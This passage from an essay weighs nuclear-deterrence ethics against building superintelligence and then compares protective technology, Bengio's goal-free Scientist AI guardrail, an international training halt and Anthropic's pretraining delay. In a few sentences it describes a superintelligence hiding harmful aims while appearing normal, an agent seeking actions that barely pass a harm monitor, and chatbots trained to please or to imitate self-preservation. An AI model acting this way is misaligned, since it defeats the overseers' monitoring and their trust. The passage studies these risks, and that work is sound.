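In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey also argued against deterrence without adding up lives. Drivers impose risks on one another, but they also share the benefits of driving, so the arrangement is roughly fair. Non-nuclear countries had no such arrangement with the nuclear powers. In 1985, about two-thirds of humanity lived in countries that did not practise nuclear deterrence. Those countries could not impose a similar risk in return, and the nuclear powers were trying hard to prevent them from gaining the ability to do so.

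Lackey also compared the size of the risks from deterrence and driving. If a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Deterrence would therefore be deadlier than driving if it led to such a war more than once in 10,000 years on average. Lackey doubted that anyone could honestly expect deterrence to last that long without a catastrophe.

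A supporter of deterrence can reply that other countries also benefited from peace between the superpowers. Nye credits deterrence with contributing to the longest period without great-power war since the modern state system began. But that benefit would have to be large and likely enough to justify endangering people who never chose the risk.

### Accepting deterrence on conditions

Many people who disliked deterrence thought that ending it abruptly would be worse. In their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, the American Catholic bishops accepted deterrence morally, but only on strict conditions. They said countries could keep nuclear weapons to prevent others from using theirs, but not to seek superiority or fight a nuclear war, and only as a step towards disarmament.

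Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant who accepted deterrence himself, objected in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that the letter tolerated nuclear weapons while condemning virtually every use of them. He thought this position was flawed in practice and in logic. A government that has promised never to fire its missiles will have trouble deterring an attack with them.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka argued that intending to do something can be right even when doing it would be wrong. Once an attack has come, retaliation would kill innocent people and protect nobody. But if the sincere intention to retaliate prevents the attack, no one ever has to act on it. Kavka wrote in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that such intentions "may pave the road to heaven". Others refused to separate the morality of the intention from that of the act. Dworkin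 argued in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Lackey held that a low chance of having to carry out a murderous threat does not affect the morality of the intention behind it.

Nye's book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) also accepted deterrence on conditions. He asked about motives, means and consequences, and derived five maxims:

- Treat self-defence as a just but limited cause.
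- Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
- Minimise harm to innocent people.
- Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
- Rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

The Church later withdrew its acceptance. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons, citing the risk of accidental detonation, and the Vatican ratified the new treaty banning them. In Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral. The Church had accepted deterrence as a step towards disarmament, but more than thirty years later the nuclear powers were still modernising their arsenals.

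Withdrawing permission for a technology is useful only if people can still act on that decision. Governments have been able to reduce the nuclear danger while living with it, cutting the world's stock of warheads by more than four-fifths since its peak in the 1980s. With a superintelligence, people might be unable to withdraw their permission once it was running.

### A danger that did not have to exist

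The choice about AI differs from the one philosophers debated about nuclear deterrence. Kavka's superpower already faced an armed rival, whose missiles would remain even if the superpower disarmed. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so there would be none to fear if every developer refrained from building one.

The decision to build the first atomic bomb is a closer precedent. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for this reason, but almost none of his colleagues did. Anyone who builds a dangerous technology because of a rival should therefore keep checking what the rival is doing, and be willing to stop if the rival turns out not to be a threat.

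Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought about extinction much as Schell later did. In a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, he said that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity by igniting the atmosphere. Yet according to Buck, he would have gone ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, a limit thousands of times stricter than Aaronson's 2%. In 2025, Max Tegmark and colleagues named the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI the "Compton constant". Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate it before they build such a system, as the physicists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere before the Trinity test.

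### What the gamble would prevent

Whether the case for building AI resembles Kavka's case for deterrence depends on which disaster AI is supposed to prevent. If that disaster is extinction by war or disease, then building AI and not building it risk the same outcome. There is no ratio like Lackey's fifteen to dispute, and Kavka's limit on how unequal the disasters may be is easily met. His principle then agrees with the net-risk test.

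The principle that Kavka used to defend deterrence also requires only a ranking of the risks, which is useful because nobody can measure them. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both the specialists and the superforecasters rated extinction by AI as more likely than extinction by all the other named hazards combined. Given that ranking, Kavka's principle would count against launching a superintelligence, unless AI would remove some larger danger that the forecasts left out.

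The argument for building advanced AI is closer to the Cold War argument if the disaster to be prevented is domination by a rival. Suppose a government thinks that launching an advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that holding back has a 30% chance of letting an authoritarian rival rule the world by means that carry no extinction risk. Kavka's principle would favour launching if the two disasters were comparable. Weighing expected harm would rule it out if extinction were more than three times as bad as domination.

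Jaspers's argument might be stronger now than in 1958, because a ruler with a superintelligence might be able to prevent revolt forever. Russell's hope that tyrannies eventually end would then be misplaced, and such a regime would be an existential catastrophe. Arendt's objection would still stand, since nobody has the authority to choose death for everyone who would rather live under the tyrant.

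### Threats and running systems

Deterrence succeeds when nobody fires the missiles, whereas people would build a superintelligence in order to run it. This difference spares AI developers one moral problem. A government that practises deterrence has to threaten, and perhaps intend, to kill millions of civilians, while developers can hope that their systems will never harm anyone. The objections to wicked intentions that troubled Kavka and the bishops therefore do not apply to developers, but the objection that they endanger people without permission still does.

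The same difference makes an unaligned superintelligence harder to guard against. Missiles have no aims, so a disaster requires someone to launch them or a machine to malfunction, whereas a superintelligence might pursue harmful aims while appearing to work normally. Its makers would also face something like Nye's usability paradox. A system unable to affect anything would be fairly safe, but it could not stop a pandemic. The more freedom they gave it to prevent disasters, the more harm it could do if its aims were wrong.

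### How many people hold the trigger

Three countries had nuclear weapons when Jaspers wrote his book, and nine have them now. McMahan warned that most arguments for keeping a deterrent apply equally to any country, so each country that relies on them encourages others to arm. AI companies have the same problem, since any company that thinks itself careful can use its rivals as an excuse to build advanced AI.

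Lackey also dismissed the claim that the United States had contributed to the world's safety by not starting a preventive war. He replied that drivers deserve no special credit for staying sober, because that is already their duty. Similarly, an AI company deserves little credit for precautions that anyone handling something so dangerous would owe the public.

Giving up the technology unilaterally would also achieve less with AI than with nuclear weapons. Lackey expected one-sided disarmament to make the worst war much smaller because a nuclear war between two powers takes two arsenals. A single unaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, whoever built it. One developer's withdrawal therefore lowers the risk only if it reduces the number of dangerous AI systems launched or influences other developers. This makes unilateral restraint less reliable than in the nuclear case and agreement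 among all developers more valuable.

Deterrence has no natural counterpart in an AI race. A leader who considers a nuclear attack knows that the other side can retaliate. A company about to launch a superintelligence faces no such threat, and the prospect of dying with everyone else will restrain its leaders only if they believe the system is dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments could supply the missing threat through "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage any project that is about to give it dominance. But governments can detect a missile launch far more easily than they can judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, so they might attack too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war.

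As with nuclear deterrence, far more people would bear the risk than would decide whether to take it. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which together have only about a fifth of the world's population. Lackey's complaint on behalf of non-nuclear countries therefore applies at least as strongly to AI. Seager suggested that a form of deterrence that put no outsiders in danger might be more acceptable, but nobody could design a superintelligence that endangered only the countries that built it.

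### Whether survival shows that the risk was justified

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some people take this as proof that deterrence works. Weiner (2023) describes the usual account of Cold War accidents, in which calm decisions and working safeguards prevented disaster. Weiner also presents the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's alternative explanation that humanity was lucky.

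Eighty years without a nuclear war cannot settle how high the annual risk has been. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding a nuclear war for eighty years would still have been about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

A good outcome would not show that nuclear deterrence was a wise gamble. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still taken an unreasonable risk. Defenders of deterrence have to show that it was the best choice given what people knew at the time. This requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which nobody can test by rerunning the Cold War with one side disarmed.

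Nye's better argument for optimism is that people learn, so one year's events change the next year's odds. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened everyone in 1962. Critics of deterrence compare it to flipping a coin until it comes up heads, which assumes that the odds never change. If every forty years brought an independent 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance over 8,000 years would be about 87% (Nye gives 99%). In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), Nye quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year, and people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the chance for all future time is only about 5%. Nye thinks "we can live moral lives with that probability".

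This is a weaker precedent for AI than it might seem. Nye was accepting a 5% risk of nuclear war, not of extinction. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, he was accepting an extinction risk of about 1 in 20,000, far below the 5% or 10% that many people give for launching superintelligence. Schell's readers may have thought extinction much more likely than that, and some of them supported deterrence anyway, but their willingness to take the risk does not show that they were entitled to take it.

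The learning Nye describes also depends on close calls that people survive. AI developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, as long as those failures resemble the ones a superintelligence would produce.

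## Options between racing ahead and giving up advanced AI

Kavka's superpower could keep its missiles or give them up. People deciding about AI have more choices, and the objection that no option is free of risk is strongest when they consider only the two extremes. If humanity had to launch a superintelligence now or never have one, a large enough background risk could justify the launch. That risk would be a much weaker reason to launch if people could remove most of it in some safer way.

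In the law of self-defence, you may not shoot an attacker if you could just as safely shut the door. The same principle applied to extinction is the *necessity condition*, under which people may impose one risk to remove another only if no less risky means would work as well.

Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 2% risk of extinction over the next century. The other figures here are invented too.

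| Option | Other risks that remain | AI risk added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.0% | None | 2.0% |
| Launch superintelligence | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Build protective technology | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Building superintelligence is safer than doing nothing, but it fails the necessity condition because protective technology leaves a slightly lower total risk of extinction and imposes only a tenth of the risk that superintelligence does.

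More often, the safer means will remove less risk. If protective technology removed only half a point of the 2%, the total would be 1.6%, and the condition would no longer rule out superintelligence. Superintelligence should still be compared with protective technology, because people could have that instead. Superintelligence would impose 0.9 points more AI risk than protective technology and remove 1.3 points more of the other risks. Someone who counts an imposed point as 1.5 times as bad as a point people fail to prevent would prefer superintelligence to doing nothing (a weighted harm of 1.5 against a benefit of 1.8), but would narrowly prefer protective technology to superintelligence (1.35 against 1.3).

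The condition also applies to restraint. Governments that enforced a ban with airstrikes would impose a risk of war, so they would have to show that nothing gentler would work.

### Building protective technology first

Governments could pay for defences against particular dangers before anyone builds more general AI. Many of these defences need little or no AI, including telescopes, wastewater monitoring, better masks, emergency food supplies and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Narrow AI, which works in only one field, can help design vaccines and identify unusual viruses.

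Most scientific research also stays within one field. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that specialised systems, such as software that predicts how proteins fold, might therefore be enough for now, or could at least assist human researchers. For problems that need broader thinking, they suggest using a powerful general system to train narrow ones limited to the relevant science. That would make this option much less appealing, since somebody would have to build the general system first.

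Protective technology also lowers the maximum risk worth accepting from a later AI launch. The nuclear and biological specialists put the background risk at about 2% a century, with pathogens accounting for about 1.3 percentage points. If better defences halved the risk from pathogens, about 1.35% would remain, and a launch riskier than that could no longer lower the total risk. On the superforecasters' figures, the same defences would make little difference, because those forecasters attribute most of a much smaller background risk to nuclear war, which vaccines can't prevent. Unforeseen dangers would also remain, because nobody can prepare specific defences against them.

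Narrow tools may not be enough even against the dangers they address. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect some weapons, possibly including biological ones, to stay cheap to use and extremely hard to stop. AI might also become able to break into power grids before anyone uses it to fix the software that runs them.

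This is a good reply to people who would let AI advance and trust society to adapt, but it is weaker against people who would both build defences and hold back superintelligence. Superintelligence might make possible two of Scher and colleagues' examples, advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation, and without it people might not face them for a long time.

Another worry is that narrow tools will speed up general AI, because both use the same kinds of chips and companies can spend profits from narrow tools on larger general models. So far, narrow tools have mostly borrowed ideas from general AI rather than supplied them. Programs that predict protein shapes and design genomes, for example, use methods that researchers developed for language. The worry about money and chips is harder to dismiss, but it applies to nearly all commercial AI, and governments could pay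 for telescopes and masks without helping AI companies.

The more direct AI risk is that people will misuse software that designs proteins and genomes. A government can close a programme it regrets, but it can't recall designs that researchers have already published. Any country can start such a programme without waiting for the others. DNA screening, however, works only if nearly every supplier takes part, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't.

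### Systems that answer questions without pursuing goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a more ambitious alternative, which they call Scientist AI. Most leading companies are trying to build *agents*, systems that choose actions to reach a goal. A Scientist AI would only explain and predict. It might predict which drug is most likely to work, but people would decide whether to make it.

The design has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

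P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor on the right favours simple theories, and the second favours theories that fit the data. The other part, a neural network, answers questions by averaging over the theories. If theories with 70% of the weight imply that a drug works, and the rest imply that it doesn't, the network gives a 70% probability that the drug works.

Today's chatbots learn from human writing and then from human approval. Bengio and colleagues think this can teach a system to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and to please people instead of informing them. A Scientist AI would treat writing as evidence to explain. For example, a web page claiming that a drug works shows only that somebody wrote the claim, perhaps because it is true or because the writer sells the drug.

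Researchers could use the Scientist AI to find the experiments most likely to settle a question, then carry them out themselves. They could also use it to study whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. Finally, it could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

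The guardrail's limit would have to be extremely low. If it allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, a million actions a day just below that limit would carry about a 31% chance of catastrophe within a year. Ordinary actions would be far safer, but an agent with harmful aims might look for actions that just pass.

#### Whether it would stay free of goals

Developers usually give a system goals by rewarding it for what its actions achieve. They would instead train a Scientist AI on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. It would also keep no memory between questions. A theory with a hidden aim would start out less probable, because it would need a longer description and each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability.

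Even a system without goals could influence the world. If it confidently forecasts that a bank will fail, the bank's customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the system for the probability of an event in an imagined world where its answer has no effect.

A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), makes the case more formally. It proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm despite its guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If training never rewards the consequences of answers, that rare pattern could arise only by accident.

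The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among possible predictors and that training does not favour them. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The design also depends on sorting every source into things somebody claimed and things somebody directly observed or proved. The researchers have listed what that step must achieve but do not yet have an algorithm for it. The proof is a good reason to try the design, but it is not evidence of how a finished system would behave.

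Misuse may be the larger problem. Anyone with a Scientist AI could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next step toward a goal, taking that step and reporting the result. The system's safety therefore depends on the people who control it, and they can't recall a stolen copy.

Any developer could build a Scientist AI alone. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 to build one, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. A Scientist AI would protect people from other companies' agents only if those companies agreed to use it or governments required them to.

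A Scientist AI might remove a fair amount of background risk by helping with vaccines and early warnings, but people would have to act on its advice, and it could not stop a general from firing a missile. Bengio and colleagues themselves suggest that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one. In that case, Scientist AI would only postpone the risky launch of a superintelligent agent. Postponing could still satisfy the necessity condition, since a later launch by people who understood the system better would be a less risky means than a launch today.

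### An international halt that governments can lift

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join over time.

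The main limits concern training, the process by which a model learns. They depend on the total number of arithmetic operations used:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, they need neither.

These limits are strict enough to rule out training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They could also block narrow tools. Training the largest version of Evo 2, the genome-design program, took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a successor would need to qualify for the exceptions that Scher and colleagues want for safe, specialised AI.

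Governments could check compliance because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two to four years to complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Officials would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would need physical access until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the chips.

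Limits on computing power would not be enough for long on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would achieve what takes 10<sup>24</sup> now. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have provided roughly two years' worth of such progress. So the draft would also ban research into better general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

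Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. Governments might abuse the powers they gained, though Scher and colleagues expect that a race would concentrate power far more. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go as far as disrupting a project that broke the rules. Disrupting a nuclear-armed state's project could start a nuclear war, which is one of the dangers people hoped AI would prevent.

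#### Starting and ending the halt

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they would begin with measures that build trust and openness, then tighten the limits as political support grew. There are small signs of a start, such as the recent White House steps Amodei mentions to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The halt could end once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and agreed on which methods work. Before ending it, Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A less drastic plan from the AI Futures Project, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making companies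 more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting until 2040 would add about 1.4 percentage points of risk from other dangers.

Critics worry that a halt would never end, but also that it would end too abruptly. Factories could keep making chips during a halt, so developers would then have far more computing power than anyone had used for training. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the same budget would buy 16 times as much after a decade. A developer who used all of it at once might skip several levels of ability that researchers had never been able to test.

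Governments could prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit slowly. If they tripled it every year, a thousandfold increase would take a little over six years. But this works only if the agreement holds while the limit rises, when every country has the most to gain from getting ahead. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would be safer, since a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against that to keep the benefits of existing AI.

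#### Whether states would join

Critics say no country will stop, because its rival would win. Scher and colleagues accept that a US halt without China would gain only about six months, and that a halt by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when stopping would serve a state's own interests. Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that wins after pausing has no such chance. ("Pausing" here means taking every precaution, so one state still wins in the end. It resembles a slow and careful race more than a permanent halt.)

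A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to each. If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C > (W/r)(1 − e<sup>−B</sup>)q − 1

Here r is the 15% risk, q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is the head start gained by racing. B is r divided by a measure of uncertainty about building superintelligence, so more uncertainty means a smaller head start. If the uncertainty is 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning.

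For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Assumptions | A joint pause can hold | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.1 | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.2 | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, uncertainty 0.1 | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each should pause whatever the other does. In between, each does best by doing what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

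A lead makes the leading state more willing to pause and its rival less willing. If the leading state has a 73% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will join a pause once C is above 0.4, but its rival will join only if C is above 2.8.

These thresholds look low for an outcome that includes human extinction, but they depend heavily on the 15%, and a government will act on that figure only if it believes it. If racing brought the same head start at a risk of only 1%, the thresholds in the first row would rise from 1.6 to about 38 and from 8.9 to about 171. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks in 2023. This is decent evidence of public worry, but weak evidence of what American or Chinese leaders would accept in a negotiation.

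Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real states can change course, that more than two might compete, and that a government could choose something between racing and pausing. The model doesn't cover verification either. So it refutes the claim that a moratorium must go against a state's interests, but it doesn't show whether one would today.

### Slowing down by one company

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted the decision,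 and Amodei would extend the delay if necessary.

In his September essay, Amodei presented his company's approach as a middle way between building recklessly fast and not building at all. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland, who reports the figure, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. During Bostrom's short pause before deployment, by contrast, researchers would test a finished superintelligence.

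Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model to help develop better ones. The wait addresses the danger that AI will speed up its own improvement until nobody can follow it. Amodei would like a law setting the wait at 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research |
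| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |

Lifland's estimates assume that developers keep up the waiting periods throughout the rapid growth in AI abilities. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. Researchers would lose little because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might bring an extra year or two.

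In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He wants the driver to stop. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, but now thinks the proposal is closer to 85.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects focused on alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Over six weeks, 100 people do about eleven and a half person-years of work. If this work makes the next model safer, it will have been useful even if the model arrives only three days later than it otherwise would have.

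At a background risk of 0.1% a year, three days of delay add a negligible risk of about 1 in 120,000. A company has more reason to worry about being overtaken. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter imagines a company that expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI quickly itself, but only 60% if a rival does. If a delay cuts this company's chance of being first from 50% to 45%, it must also raise the chance of a good outcome when the company is first from 80% to a little over 82% to compensate, unless rivals slow down too.

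Another commenter suspected that Anthropic had reached a natural break between models and would use the computing power for later stages of training. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, which is a weakness of any voluntary pause. Many people inside the industry also want something firmer than that. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

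### The options compared

| Option | Background risks it leaves | AI risks it adds | Who must cooperate | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective technology first | Most of the risk of nuclear war, and unforeseen dangers | Misuse of design tools, some help to general AI | One government can start, but DNA screening needs nearly all suppliers | Yes, apart from published designs |
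| Scientist AI | Dangers that require action as well as advice | Misuse, theft, conversion into an agent | One developer can build it, but others must agree to use it as a guardrail | Yes, unless somebody copies it |
| International halt | All of them while it lasts | Secret projects, conflict over enforcement, an abrupt restart | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | Yes, though an orderly restart needs continued agreement |
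| Slowing by one company | All of them | A less careful rival may move ahead | Nobody else | Yes, immediately |

The entries for a single company are the best supported. Anthropic delayed a model without needing anyone's permission and can resume whenever it chooses. A six-week delay does nothing about pandemics or nuclear war. Wastewater monitoring and the successful moving of an asteroid are also good evidence that protective technology can come before superintelligence. Any estimate of how much extinction risk such measures would remove is a guess.

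The claim that a halt would need broad participation is well supported too, since several companies in at least two countries can build advanced AI. Governments could probably find large training projects today because these still take thousands of chips, but nobody has tested the full system of inspections and research limits. The estimates of how much waiting periods delay AI agree, but Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The least certain claim is that a Scientist AI would be both useful and free of goals, which nobody can check until someone builds one.
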